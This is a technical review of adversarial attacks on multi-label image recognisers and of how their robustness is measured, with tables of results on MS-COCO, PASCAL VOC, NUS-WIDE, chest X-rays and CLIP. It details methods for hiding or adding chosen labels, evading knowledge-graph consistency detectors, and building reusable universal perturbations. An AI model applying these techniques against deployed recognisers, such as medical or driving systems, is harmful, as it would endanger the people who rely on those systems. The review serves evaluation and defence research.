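A careful attacker can remove an important label and keep the top-k scores high. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, designed an attack for this. If S is the set of labels to remove, the attack minimises the size of the change plus two penalties:

max( highest score in S − (k+1)th-highest score overall, 0 )

max( kth-highest score overall − lowest score among the other correct labels, 0 )

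The first penalty pushes the labels in S out of the top k, and the second pulls the other correct labels in. Suppose an image shows a person, a dog and a car, and the top-2 list is "person" and "dog". If the attack replaces "person" with "car", both labels on the list are still correct, so P@2 stays at 100%.

On MS-COCO images, with "person" as the label to remove and k = 10, the attack removed the label every time and lowered P@10 by 7 percentage points on average. On the same task, a multi-label Carlini-Wagner attack removed "person" from 98% of the images but lowered P@10 by 54 points, so it also removed several other labels unnecessarily. The first attack changed the images about half as much.

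This trick works only if the image has a spare correct label to fill the gap. Sun and colleagues therefore used only images with more than k correct labels, and for k = 10 their figures are consistent with a sample of only 82 images. If an image's correct labels are all in the list already, a wrong label has to replace the missing one, and the image's P@k drops by 1/k.

Averages can hide a lost label even without such a careful attack. If an attack cuts the AP for "person" on MS-COCO from 100% to 0 and leaves the other 79 labels alone, mAP falls by only 1.25 points, which a reader could take for a sign of robustness. For a driving system, losing "person" could be the only loss that matters. Results for each label would reveal it, but many papers give only totals. *MLA-CoE*, from November 2026, still sums up each attack with one success rate and several measures of the size of the change.

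An attack may also have to produce a believable list of labels. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* reports that simple extensions of single-label attacks break known relations between labels, for instance by removing "animal" but leaving "dog", and that an automatic check can detect this. An attack that removes the intended label may still fail against a system with such a check.

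### How many labels can one budget flip?

An attacker who only wants to do as much damage as possible must also choose which labels to attack. There are about 24 million ways to choose five labels out of 80, and the five that are easiest to flip one at a time may be hard to flip together.

Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, turned this choice into a measure of robustness. For an image x and a budget μ, they define

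C*(x) = the largest number of labels that a single change r can flip, with ‖r‖ ≤ μ

The higher C* is, the more "attackable" the recogniser is on that image. Yang and colleagues classify the search for C* as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore estimate it with a greedy search, which builds up a set S of labels to flip:

1. Start with S empty and the image unaltered.
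2. For each label outside S, run a targeted attack that flips it together with everything in S.
3. Add one of the labels that needed the smallest increase in the size of the change, choosing at random among the best few.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the change exceeds the budget.

This takes a lot of computation. With 80 labels, it takes 394 separate attacks to find a set of five. Yang and colleagues' faster version, Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE), needs only four. Instead of attacking every candidate, GASE estimates how far each label is from flipping:

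dⱼ = |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖

This distance is the gap between the label's logit and the threshold, here 0, divided by the length of the logit's gradient. For example, if "person" has a logit of 3 and a gradient of length 6, its distance is 0.5. If "car" has a logit of −1 and a gradient of length 1, its distance is 1. GASE would pick "person" first, although "car" is closer to the threshold in logits. It then runs one targeted attack on the whole set, recomputes the distances on the altered image, and picks again. The estimate of attackability is the average size of S over all the images.

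Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the greedy search, but it covers a different quantity from C*. They define

ψ(S) = |S| − g(S)

where g(S) is the squared length of the smallest change needed for S. They argue that ψ is submodular, meaning that a label adds less to it the larger the set already is. A known theorem then guarantees that a randomised greedy search reaches at least a quarter of the highest possible ψ. If the best set has ten labels and a cost of 2, its ψ is 8, and the greedy search is certain only of reaching 2, perhaps with three labels at a cost of 1.

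The guarantee also depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, g becomes 65,025 times as large, while the number of labels stays the same. The proof also treats each label's score as a linear function of the pixels, which is only an approximation for a deep network.

The experiments are better evidence for GASE than the guarantee is. Yang and colleagues tested it on photographs, satellite images, proteins and descriptions of spyware apps. On all four datasets, it flipped about as many labels as the full greedy search, or more. Both methods flipped clearly more labels than choosing labels at random or by how easily each one flips alone, especially at small budgets.

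Another method in the comparison maximized the total loss and did badly. Yang and colleagues explain that the loss can also rise when the attack pushes labels that are already wrong further from the threshold. Many fixed-budget attacks that use binary cross-entropy have the same weakness.

GASE can use any targeted attack. When Yang and colleagues replaced PGD with a Carlini-Wagner attack, the results on the spyware data were similar, but the Carlini-Wagner version flipped fewer labels than the PGD version against the most heavily defended classifiers. They attribute the difference to limits they had placed on its parameter search to save time, so these classifiers looked more robust partly because the search was incomplete.

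They also used GASE to compare defences. A penalty that favours simpler, low-rank weights in the network's last layer reduced attackability more than training on attacked images did. At its strongest setting, however, the penalty cut one PASCAL VOC recogniser's F1-score, averaged over labels, from 73.6% to 14.3% on unaltered images. A low count of flipped labels is little evidence of a good defence if the recogniser already misses most labels without an attack.

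If an attack flips a set of labels within the budget, C* is at least the size of that set, but a better search might find a larger one. GASE can also overcount by one label, because the algorithm as printed adds a label before it checks whether the change is still within the budget.

### What the altered answer is compared with

A tester needs a reference answer to count flipped labels, which can be the human annotations or the recogniser's own answer before the attack. Suppose an image shows a person and a dog, but the recogniser returns "person" and "car", and an attack then removes "car". The attack has flipped a label and succeeded if the reference is the recogniser's earlier answer, even though it has reduced the number of mistakes from two to one when measured against the annotations.

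The two references agree if the tester attacks only images that the recogniser labels perfectly. Liu and colleagues did this, as did Yang and colleagues when they compared search methods. But perfect answers are more common on simple images. The MS-COCO images that Liu and colleagues attacked averaged 1.64 labels, compared with 2.9 in the whole collection, so their test mostly left out the crowded scenes that make multi-label recognition hard.

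*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), which tests classifiers of medical papers, reports the F1-score on altered inputs, the drop from the original score, and a success rate that counts only inputs the classifier got right before the attack. These measures can rank models differently. If one model falls from 80% to 60% and another from 62% to 58%, the second loses less, but the first still scores higher under attack.

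Missing annotations cause a subtler error. Suppose the recogniser correctly finds a bicycle that the annotators overlooked in a street photograph. This counts as a mistake under the annotations, so an attack that hides the bicycle improves the recogniser's score. An attack that follows the annotations will instead try to strengthen the "bicycle" label, wasting part of its budget on something the recogniser already has right.

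Counting added and removed labels separately makes such errors easier to spot. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) makes a similar point about errors in training labels. Typically only 10–25% of entries in a multi-label dataset are positive, so flipping entries at random mostly adds false labels and hardly tests the effect of missing ones. On MS-COCO, where images have an average of 2.9 labels out of 80, about 96% of random flips would add a label.

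The threshold can matter as much as the annotations. When Song and colleagues tried to reverse all 20 labels on PASCAL VOC 2012 images, their Rank I attack left fewer than 1% of label pairs out of the order the attacker wanted. But 90% of the labels were still on their original side of the 0.5 threshold, so a recogniser using that threshold would have output nearly the same labels as before.

A label's score can also fall below 0.5 while the label stays among the highest-ranked. In tests by Su and colleagues, a single gradient-sign step pushed about 47% of the correct labels on PASCAL VOC 2012 below 0.5, but its soft success rate was 31% for a top-3 list and only 15% for a top-10 list.

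A robustness test should use the threshold that worked best on unaltered images and keep it fixed throughout the attack. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −4 would undo the fade on all three example images and make every answer right again, but in practice the operator of a recogniser doesn't know that an attack has lowered the scores, or by how much.

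## Why do labels get in each other's way during an attack?

A multi-label recogniser gives each label its own score, but all the scores come from one network and depend on many of the same visual features. Wheels, for instance, are evidence for "bicycle", "car" and "vehicle". An attack that weakens this evidence to remove one label will usually change the scores of others too. In a single-label classifier the side effect is predictable, because removing the top label always puts another one in its place. With several labels, as Mahmood and Elhamifar point out, attacking one may change none, some or all of the rest.

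The paper's main example is an image for which the recogniser returns "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle", "vehicle", "person" and "organism". An attack on "bicycle" removes that label, but "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" remain at every budget below 0.2. Above 0.125, the attack also changes "person", which was not a target. Every budget therefore has at least one of these faults, and those between 0.125 and 0.2 have both. If these budgets are on the 0-to-1 scale that the paper uses elsewhere, they are very large (0.125 is about 32 grey levels). The paper's main tests on PASCAL VOC and NUS-WIDE use 0.01.

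The two faults have different causes. An attack that removes the label for the only vehicle in an image should also remove "vehicle", because the first label implies the second. "Person" probably changes because people and bicycles often appear in the same photographs. Mahmood and Elhamifar suspect that networks learn to treat many such coincidences as evidence. Labels may still interfere with each other when neither connection exists. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021), which studies how to fool one classifier while sparing others, notes that noise aimed at one classifier can affect the others even when their concepts are unrelated.

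### Checking the list against a graph

If an attack removes "car" but leaves its parent label, "vehicle", the leftover label is a clue that a defender can use. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* describes an automatic check that uses a graph of parent and child labels from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Adding parents such as "vehicle" and "organism" expands PASCAL VOC's 20 labels to 35, and the recogniser learns all 35.

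The paper gives two rules for a consistent answer. A parent label that is present must have at least one child present, and a parent whose children are all absent must be absent too. These rules are logically equivalent, and neither forbids "bicycle" without "wheeled vehicle", although the paper describes that combination as a possible sign of an attack. A complete check must also require that a child is present only if its parent is.

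Mahmood and Elhamifar tried the check on four attacks, all using PGD with binary cross-entropy. The plain attack changes one target label and ignores the rest. A second version adds a loss to hold every other label fixed. The two graph attacks first add to the target set any related labels that must change to keep the list consistent. One then ignores the remaining labels, and the other holds them fixed. With a budget of 0.004, about one grey level, all four attacks changed their targets on at least 97% of images. The table gives the percentage of these successes that the check detected on ML-GCN, a recogniser that explicitly learns relations between labels.

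| Attack | VOC, near the target | VOC, whole graph | NUS-WIDE, near the target | NUS-WIDE, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.3 | 71.9 | 44.1 | 95.2 |
| Plain, others held | 94.9 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| Graph | 4.4 | 45.0 | 19.3 | 84.3 |
| Graph, others held | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Holding the other labels makes the plain attack much easier to detect near the target, because it removes "bicycle" but preserves "vehicle". Without the extra loss that holds them, the attack often removes related labels too. The graph attack keeps the labels around the target consistent but often makes a distant group of related labels inconsistent, for instance by removing "person" and leaving "organism". The whole-graph figures are more useful because a defender doesn't know the target in advance. On the other two recognisers in the test, the whole-graph check caught between 37% and 92% of plain attacks,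 and again none of the graph attacks that held the remaining labels.

These rates cover only attacked images, so they don't measure false alarms. Some false alarms seem unavoidable. A photograph of a tractor should be labeled "vehicle", but PASCAL VOC has no label for tractors, so a correct answer would break the first rule.

### Rejecting images that break the rules

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, built a defence on the same idea, with a wider range of rules. One of theirs is that anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird. They turn each rule into a penalty that grows as the scores violate it. For "every cat is an animal" the penalty is

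p(cat) · (1 − p(animal))

The defence checks the predicted labels against rules such as "a cat is an animal". The penalty for breaking this rule is the "cat" score multiplied by one minus the "animal" score. With scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal", the penalty is 0.72. If "animal" rises to 0.95, the penalty drops to 0.045. The defence adds up the penalties for all the rules and rejects an image if the total exceeds a threshold, which Melacci and colleagues set to reject about 10% of unaltered validation images. Another rule requires at least one label to be present, so the defence can also catch an attack that suppresses every label. The same penalties can be part of the training loss, to encourage consistent predictions on unlabelled images.

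The attack used to test the defence targets the logits, in the style of Carlini and Wagner. It lowers the logit of the weakest correct label and raises that of the strongest wrong one, switching to another label once a logit is far enough past the threshold. This worked better than attacking all the labels together. An attacker who knows the rules adds the total penalty to the loss, which steers the search towards images that the defence will accept.

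One of their datasets has 33 labels for seven animal species and their features, such as "feathers" and "hoofs". The score under attack is the share of images the model either classifies correctly or rejects. With an L2 budget of 0.5, their best model scored 98.3% against an attacker who didn't know the rules and 60.7% against one who did. Without the rejection step, the same model scored 76.7% and 31.7% against these attackers, respectively.

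However, the two attackers differed in their access to the network as well as their knowledge of the rules. The first had to craft images on a substitute model, while the second had the target network itself. A standard attack from AutoAttack, run directly on the network without knowledge of the rules, lowered the score to 66.6%. Most of the drop from 98.3% therefore seems to come from access to the network. On the other four models with a rejection step, this standard attack did more damage than the rule-aware one. Melacci and colleagues attribute its success to a better search procedure, with restarts and an adaptive step size. A rule-aware attack with the same procedure would probably beat both, so 60.7% is a loose upper bound on the network's worst-case score.

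The defence helped much less on CIFAR-100, where most rules, such as "every trout is a fish", only place an object in its category. Against the rule-aware attack, rejection raised the best model's score from 31.4% to 37.6%. Melacci and colleagues found that when an attack produced a wrong label, the network often predicted that label's category too. The correlations that make labels hard to attack separately therefore help an attacker get past the check. Melacci and colleagues expect that real attackers often won't know the rules, but category rules like these would be hard to keep secret.

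### How two losses cancel each other

An attacker who wants a believable list of labels also has to leave unrelated labels unchanged. Mahmood and Elhamifar found that a loss that holds those labels fixed often works almost directly against the loss on the target labels.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values. The direction that removes "bicycle" fastest is a = (3, 4), and the direction that best protects "person" is h = (−4, −3). These are almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.96 between them. A step of length 1 along a lowers the "bicycle" logit by 5. If the attack adds the two directions, it gets (−1, 1), and a step of length 1 in that direction lowers the logit by only 0.7.

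The conflict gets worse when there are more labels to protect. If the additional labels double h to (−8, −6), the sum becomes (−5, −2), and a step of length 1 raises the "bicycle" logit by 4.3, even though the attack is supposed to remove that label.

An attacker can instead subtract the part of a that lies along h. This leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which is at right angles to h. A step of length 1 in this direction lowers the "bicycle" logit by 1.4, twice as much as the first sum did, and to a first approximation has no effect on "person". The result depends only on the direction of h, not its length.

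As printed, the formulas in the 2024 paper compare the gradients of two plain losses, one for the target labels and one for the other labels. The attack raises the first loss and lowers the second, so a negative correlation between these gradients would mean that the two aims agree. The argument works if the formulas instead compare the gradients of the two terms that the attack minimises, where the first loss has its sign reversed.

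### The projected attack

The method that Mahmood and Elhamifar built on this idea, GMLA, works as follows:

1. Extend the target set with the graph. For "bicycle", add "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", unless something else in the image, such as a car, keeps them true.
2. Compute one gradient for the targets and one for all the other labels together.
3. If the two aims are almost directly opposed, take the sign of the target gradient, as PGD does, and subtract the part that lies along the other gradient. Rescale the result to fill the budget.
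4. Otherwise, scale both gradients to length 1 and combine them, so that thousands of held labels can't drown out a few targets.
5. Move the image, using momentum and a step size that adapts to progress, bring it back within the budget, and repeat from step 2.

In the largest tests, the correlation threshold separating steps 3 and 4 was −0.85. Raising it above −0.8 barely changed the success rate, which the researchers take as evidence that most of the correlations are −0.8 or lower.

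Step 3 only requires the total loss on the other labels to stay the same, not to fall, which leaves more room for the attack. One label can therefore get worse if another improves. The projection is also a shortcut that acts on the gradient's signs instead of the gradient itself, so an unlucky step can move the targets the wrong way.

On ML-GCN with NUS-WIDE, one target and a budget of 0.01, GMLA changed the target label and left a consistent list of labels on 95.8% of images. The plain attack did so on 43.5%, and the plain attack with a holding loss on 27.4%. Most of this gain must come from the graph, because the attack with the holding loss still removed its target on 96.4% of images but left related labels in place. GMLA also flipped fewer unrelated labels, 0.5% compared with 1.5% for the plain attack. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, Mahmood and Elhamifar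 (2025) went on to study changes that work on many images at once.

### When the attack is weaker than the model

Results on the OpenImages dataset, where the recogniser has 9,600 labels, show the effect of the conflict itself. Mahmood and Elhamifar's supplement compares three versions of the attack that all use the graph to extend the target set and differ only in how they treat the other labels. The table gives the percentage of images on which each version changed every target, with a budget of 0.05.

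| Labels chosen as targets | Others ignored | Losses added | Gradient projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 52.7 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 99.0 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 15.1 | 98.2 |
| 5 | 98.1 | 10.1 | 96.5 |

With five targets, a tester who added the losses would conclude that the recogniser withstands about 90% of attacks. With the same model and budget, the projected version of the attack fails on only 3.5% of images, so nearly all of the apparent robustness came from the attack's loss function.

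The added losses had caused no such trouble on smaller label sets. In the 2022 tests, the graph attack that held the remaining labels fixed combined its losses in the same way, and it changed its target labels on at least 93% of images with every recogniser. A tester who checked the loss on PASCAL VOC would not see the problem before moving to a much larger label set.

The attack that ignored the other labels did slightly better still on five targets, but it flipped 0.88% of the unrelated labels, or roughly 84 per image. The projected version flipped 0.06%, or about six per image. The version with added losses flipped the fewest, 0.02%, but this average covers only the few images on which it succeeded.

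Researchers had run into the same problem with single-label classifiers. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) studied defences that add a detector, so an attacker has to fool both it and the classifier. An attack that adds the two losses can use its perturbation budget to fool the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still gives the right answer. They call this "perturbation waste". Their projected attack had a 100% success rate against one defence, whose original evaluation had reported 2% within the same budget.

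A simpler remedy optimizes only for whichever condition the image does not yet meet. At a budget of 0.01, with the detector set so strictly that it would flag half of all ordinary images, this succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 93% for projection, probably because each step towards one condition can undo progress on the other. ML-CW has a similar weakness, because a held label can move back and forth across the threshold as the attack works on its targets.

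Projection doesn't remove every conflict. *DRIFT* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with a patch in the camera image, adds up objectives for several steps of the model's computation. A method for resolving conflicts between their gradients raised the attack's success rate from 77% to 100% with five objectives, but only from 14.9% to 30.9% with ten.

The model itself also causes some conflicts. If two labels respond to every pixel in exactly the same proportion, no small change can remove one and keep the other, and projection leaves no gradient to follow. But when the gradients are only close to opposite, with a correlation of −0.85 for example, about 53% of the target gradient's length survives the projection, so an attack that stalls there has probably missed a usable direction. A tester can check for this by measuring the correlation during the attack and by running the attack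 once without the holding loss. If the success rate is 98% without that loss and 10% with it, the lower figure isn't evidence of robustness until a projected attack has failed too.

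## How easily are ordinary multi-label recognisers fooled?

An attacker with full access to an undefended multi-label recogniser can usually hide or add a chosen label by changing the image by two or three grey levels on average. On some models, a change of about that size flips dozens of labels at once. Attackers with less access need larger changes but still often succeed. The tests used different goals, budgets and models, so most success rates are comparable only within a single test.

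### Changing a few labels

In an early test, Song and colleagues attacked a network built from Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and retrained on PASCAL VOC. Its mAP on the 2007 edition was 92% without an attack. They took 1,000 images that the network labelled perfectly and tried to make it drop one correct label, add one wrong label and leave the other eighteen unchanged. The last column gives the root mean square change per pixel value.

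| Attack | Target labels changed | Other labels disturbed | Change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 10% | 0.6% | 5.9 |
| One gradient step of fixed L2 length | 9% | 1.8% | 5.9 |
| ML-DeepFool | 29% | 0.8% | 11.1 |
| Rank I | 81% | 4.2% | 3.2 |
| ML-CW | 95% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| Rank II | 100% | 0.6% | 5.2 |

ML-CW made the smallest changes to the images and disturbed about one unrelated label in every 14 images. Rank II, which attacks the order of the labels, and the one-step attacks both made changes more than twice as large. Rank II still changed every target label, but the one-step attacks missed about 90% of them, even though Song and colleagues had tried a range of step sizes and kept the best. A tester who used only a one-step attack would therefore have thought this network fairly robust.

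Song and colleagues support their claim that JPEG compression weakens ML-CW and Rank II only with histograms for "person" and "sheep". In these, compression moved the scores back towards those of the unaltered images. They gave no success rate after compression and noted that compression doesn't always work, especially against larger changes. Ordinary file handling may spoil some attacks, but these histograms are weak evidence for JPEG as a defence.

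### Changing most of the labels

Reversing all twenty labels was harder. ML-CW changed 95% of them on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC but only 45% on the 2007 edition, with average changes of 10.0 and 9.2 grey levels. The two networks had the same design and almost the same accuracy, and Song and colleagues don't explain the gap.

PGD was missing from that comparison. Chen, Luo and colleagues later adapted PGD and other iterative attacks to multi-label recognisers, in *Comprehensive comparisons of gradient-based multi-label adversarial attacks* (2024). Liu and colleagues then used four of these versions when they compared nine attacks on the goal of showing many labels. They attacked ML-GCN and ML-LIW, their reproduction of the network from Song and colleagues. Some of the success rates, in per cent, were:

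| Recogniser and dataset | Labels to show | PGD | Gradient-sign steps with momentum | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 33 | 87.8 | 100 | 100 |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 65 | 9.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | all 81 | 0 | 83.2 | 99.2 |
| ML-GCN, MS-COCO | all 80 | 68.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| ML-LIW, MS-COCO | 65 | 88.1 | 99.6 | 100 |
| ML-LIW, MS-COCO | all 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ML-GCN, VOC 2012 | all 20 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
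| ML-LIW, VOC 2012 | all 20 | 53.3 | 97.3 | 42.2 |

ML-CW held up best as the number of labels grew, but the attacks ran under very different limits. PGD took 40 steps of 0.002, about half a grey level each, so it could change a pixel value by at most 20 grey levels. The momentum attack also took 40 steps, but each was five times as large. ML-CW kept its original settings, which allow ten rounds of 1,000 steps and don't limit the size of the change. Liu and colleagues report success rates but not the size of the changes, so ML-CW may have done better partly because it altered the images more. Even so, it had a lower success rate than both other attacks on ML-LIW with VOC 2012.

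The one-step attacks show that a smaller change can work better than a larger one. The gradient-sign step was 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. The other one-step attack had an L2 length of 1, or a third of a grey level if spread evenly over the image. On ML-GCN with VOC 2007, the smaller step produced at least two labels on 48.1% of images, and the larger step did so on 0.9%. These images averaged 1.3 labels before the attack, so more than 0.9% of them must have had two or more already. The larger step had therefore removed labels, although the goal was to add them.

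None of the nine attacks made ML-LIW predict all 80 MS-COCO labels, or all 81 NUS-WIDE labels, for even one image. But an attack counts as a failure if a single label is missing, and Liu and colleagues don't say how many labels ML-LIW predicted when the attacks failed, so these results are poor evidence of robustness.

### What a small budget can do

Van Thiel gives an example of ML-CW running without a budget on an MS-COCO image of a person and a fire hydrant. Query2Label, a recogniser that uses a transformer to look for each label, found both but also reported a car and an umbrella that weren't there. ML-CW removed all four labels and flipped 74 of the other 76. MLA-LP removed only the hydrant and the umbrella and flipped ten others, while ML-DeepFool removed all four and flipped four others.

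The 74 extra flips were intended, since the aim was to flip as many labels as possible. When Song and colleagues specified which labels ML-CW should keep, it changed almost none of them. The drawback in van Thiel's test was visible damage to the image.

Over 100 images, ML-CW flipped 76.6 labels on average, slightly more than the 73.2 flipped by a gradient-sign attack with momentum when van Thiel allowed it the same maximum change per pixel value. The momentum attack flipped 46.5 labels with a budget of 0.044 but only 40.8 with a budget of 0.99, which lets almost any pixel take almost any value. A larger budget should never reduce the number of flipped labels, so the attack at 0.99 must have missed changes that were available to it.

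The results at small budgets are more useful. The table gives the highest average number of flips among the attacks van Thiel tried. ASL is a recogniser whose training loss gives extra weight to labels that are present, because they are rare.

| Recogniser | Dataset | Budget in grey levels | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL | MS-COCO (80 labels) | 1.5 | 44.1 |
| ASL | MS-COCO | 3.1 | 70.5 |
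| Query2Label | MS-COCO | 1.5 | 11.2 |
| Query2Label | MS-COCO | 3.1 | 19.7 |
| ASL | NUS-WIDE (81 labels) | 1.8 | 12.3 |
| ASL | NUS-WIDE | 3.6 | 31.5 |
| Query2Label | NUS-WIDE | 2.8 | 11.5 |
| Query2Label | NUS-WIDE | 5.9 | 18.0 |
| ASL | VOC 2007 (20 labels) | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| ASL | VOC 2007 | 4.2 | 13.2 |

Undefended models differ a lot in how easily they are fooled. On MS-COCO, an attack with the same budget flipped about four times as many labels on ASL as on Query2Label, which was also more accurate (an mAP of 84.1% compared with 80.1%). But accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness. In tests by Liu and colleagues on VOC 2007, ML-GCN was more accurate than ML-LIW, yet PGD made ML-GCN report all 20 labels on every image and never did this to ML-LIW.

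Van Thiel flipped ten labels on the ASL model for MS-COCO even at the smallest budget, a quarter of a grey level. This attack would work only on a system that accepts unrounded pixel values, because rounding would erase the change.

Some labels are easier to flip than others. Van Thiel attacked each label separately on 100 images and found that an absent label was easier to add if its score was already fairly high (correlation 0.72 to 0.76 on three of four recognisers). Labels that were common in the training data tended to get higher scores even when absent. A false "person" is therefore likely to be easier to produce than a false label for something rare in the training data. For present labels, a higher score made removal harder, but the correlation was weaker, and the label's frequency in the training data made no significant difference.

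### Chest X-rays

Medical recognisers can fail just as badly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, tested CheXNet, which detects 14 diseases in chest X-rays. On one X-ray, it correctly gave probabilities of 95% for effusion (fluid around the lungs), 97% for an enlarged heart and 73% for partial lung collapse. A PGD attack reduced all three to below 3% and raised the probabilities of two false findings, hernia to 92% and mass to 98%.

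Four steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most four grey levels, cut CheXNet's accuracy across the test set from 86.5% to 45.5% and its area under the curve (AUC) from 0.807 to 0.308. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with a disease a higher score for that disease than a random X-ray without it. An AUC below 0.5 therefore means that, under attack, the model tended to rank X-rays without the disease above those with it.

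The same attack cut the accuracy of two single-label medical models, for melanoma and diabetic eye disease, to 0%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the multi-label model, CheXNet, is harder to attack, but the scores may not be comparable. If CheXNet's accuracy is an average over its 14 yes-or-no decisions, it can reach zero only if every decision on every X-ray is wrong. The attack was also weak, with only four steps, so a stronger one could well push CheXNet's score lower.

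### Attacks prepared in advance

The attacks described so far all compute gradients for each new image. Xu and colleagues also trained a generator, a network that takes an X-ray and outputs a change to add to it. Training requires access to the recogniser, but once trained, the generator needs only one pass per image and no gradients. With changes of up to 11 grey levels, the generator cut CheXNet's accuracy on validation images to 39.5%, a larger drop than PGD caused with a smaller limit on its changes.

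The AUC, however, fell only to 0.748. The generator probably shifted the scores of most X-rays in similar directions, which moved them to the wrong side of the threshold but largely preserved their ranking. A tester who reported only AUC would have missed most of the attack's effect.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern added to every image. Mahmood and Elhamifar studied patterns that hide a chosen set of labels wherever those labels appear. The main difficulty is the number of possible sets. Even 25 labels give 53,130 sets of five, and training a separate pattern for each would take far too long.

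One shortcut is to train one pattern per label and add up the ones needed, but these patterns interfere with each other. Mahmood and Elhamifar instead trained each label's pattern while adding random combinations of the others, so that it would still work when combined with them. They compared both approaches with patterns trained for each exact set of target labels, using an ASL recogniser, 100 labels from OpenImages and a perturbation limit of about 13 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of images on which every target label disappeared.

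| Labels to hide | Trained separately, then added | Trained to be combined | Trained for the exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 95.2 | 96.8 |

An attacker with one-time access to the recogniser can prepare 100 patterns and later hide almost any combination of the corresponding labels, without computing anything for each image. A low success rate from simply adding the patterns together would have been misleading, because the model was just as vulnerable to patterns trained to work together.

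On NUS-WIDE, a reused pattern for one label worked on 97.6% of images at the full budget, but on only 38.5% when Mahmood and Elhamifar cut the budget to 2.6 grey levels. Successful attacks also changed labels they weren't targeting. On OpenImages, they flipped 0.7% of the other labels with one target and 1.7% with twenty. On MS-COCO, they flipped about 9% even with one target. Penalising these side effects more strongly reduced them but made the attack fail more often.

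The patterns sometimes work on a recogniser that the attacker has never had access to. On NUS-WIDE, patterns trained on ASL hid a single label from another recogniser, ML-Decoder, on 89.9% of images, but patterns trained on ML-Decoder succeeded against ASL on only 33.5%. On MS-COCO, patterns transferred better from ML-Decoder to ASL (64.8%) than from ASL to ML-Decoder (42.9%). When the attacker tried to hide five labels, the rates ranged from 0% to 75.4%. One failed transfer from a substitute model is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.

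### Seeing only the labels

The most restricted attacker can submit images and see which labels come back, without any scores. Gradients are then unavailable, and most small changes produce no visible response. *MLA-CoE* describes an attack for this setting that hides one label and keeps all the others. It works backwards, starting with a large change that succeeds and then shrinking it:

1. Find the object with a separate detector, trained on other images with the same set of labels, and blur it.
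2. Check that only the chosen label has disappeared. If not, restore some regions or build a different starting image from blurred and unblurred patches.
3. Search along the line between the altered image and the original for the smallest change that still works.
4. Divide the changed pixel values into 1,000 groups. In each group, restore a random three-quarters of the values, and keep the result if the attack still succeeds.
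5. Use an evolutionary search to undo more of the change, one part of the image at a time, until the queries run out.

*MLA-CoE* tested its attack on 100 images each from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012, with up to 10,000 queries per image. An attack counted as successful only if the L2 size of its change was below 38.8, which is equivalent to moving every pixel value by 0.05. The paper reports success on 81% of the 2007 images and 91% of the 2012 images against ML-GCN, and on 66% and 73% against ML-LIW. ML-LBA, the best earlier label-only attack in the comparison, succeeded on between 30% and 51%.

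The successful changes had average L2 sizes of 13.5 to 18.6, well below the limit, but the largest change to a single pixel value averaged about 0.5, more than any of the small L∞ budgets in the white-box tests would allow. If the blurring at the start of the attack has removed a bicycle from the picture, a recogniser that no longer reports one is right. The missing label counts as a mistake only if the later steps restore enough of the bicycle for a person to recognise it. *MLA-CoE* describes the changes in the final images as visually imperceptible and gives several examples, but it doesn't report a test with human viewers.

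The attacker also needs the full list of labels and suitable images to train the detector, but these are modest requirements for a public service with ordinary labels. Withholding the scores therefore offers limited protection, although the operator would have a good chance of noticing 10,000 nearly identical queries for one image.

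## What did the CW-100 test on MS-COCO find about robust versions of CLIP?

Training CLIP on attacked images makes it harder to fool on pictures with several labels. Lu and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran CW-100 on plain CLIP and five robust versions. With an attack budget of one grey level, the best of these, the paper's own method UCAT, kept 88% of its top-3 F1-score (F1@3), while plain CLIP kept 56%. UCAT had the highest F1@3 at every budget, but other models did better on mAP. Lu and colleagues also report a second attack that they call stronger, but it was mostly much weaker on these models.

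### Trained on single objects, tested on crowded scenes

All the models start from CLIP-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures, each with one of 200 labels. During training, PGD alters each picture, and the encoder learns to handle the altered copy. The text encoder stays fixed, so a user can still write a prompt for any label. The models were then tested on MS-COCO, which has 80 labels, without further training, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.

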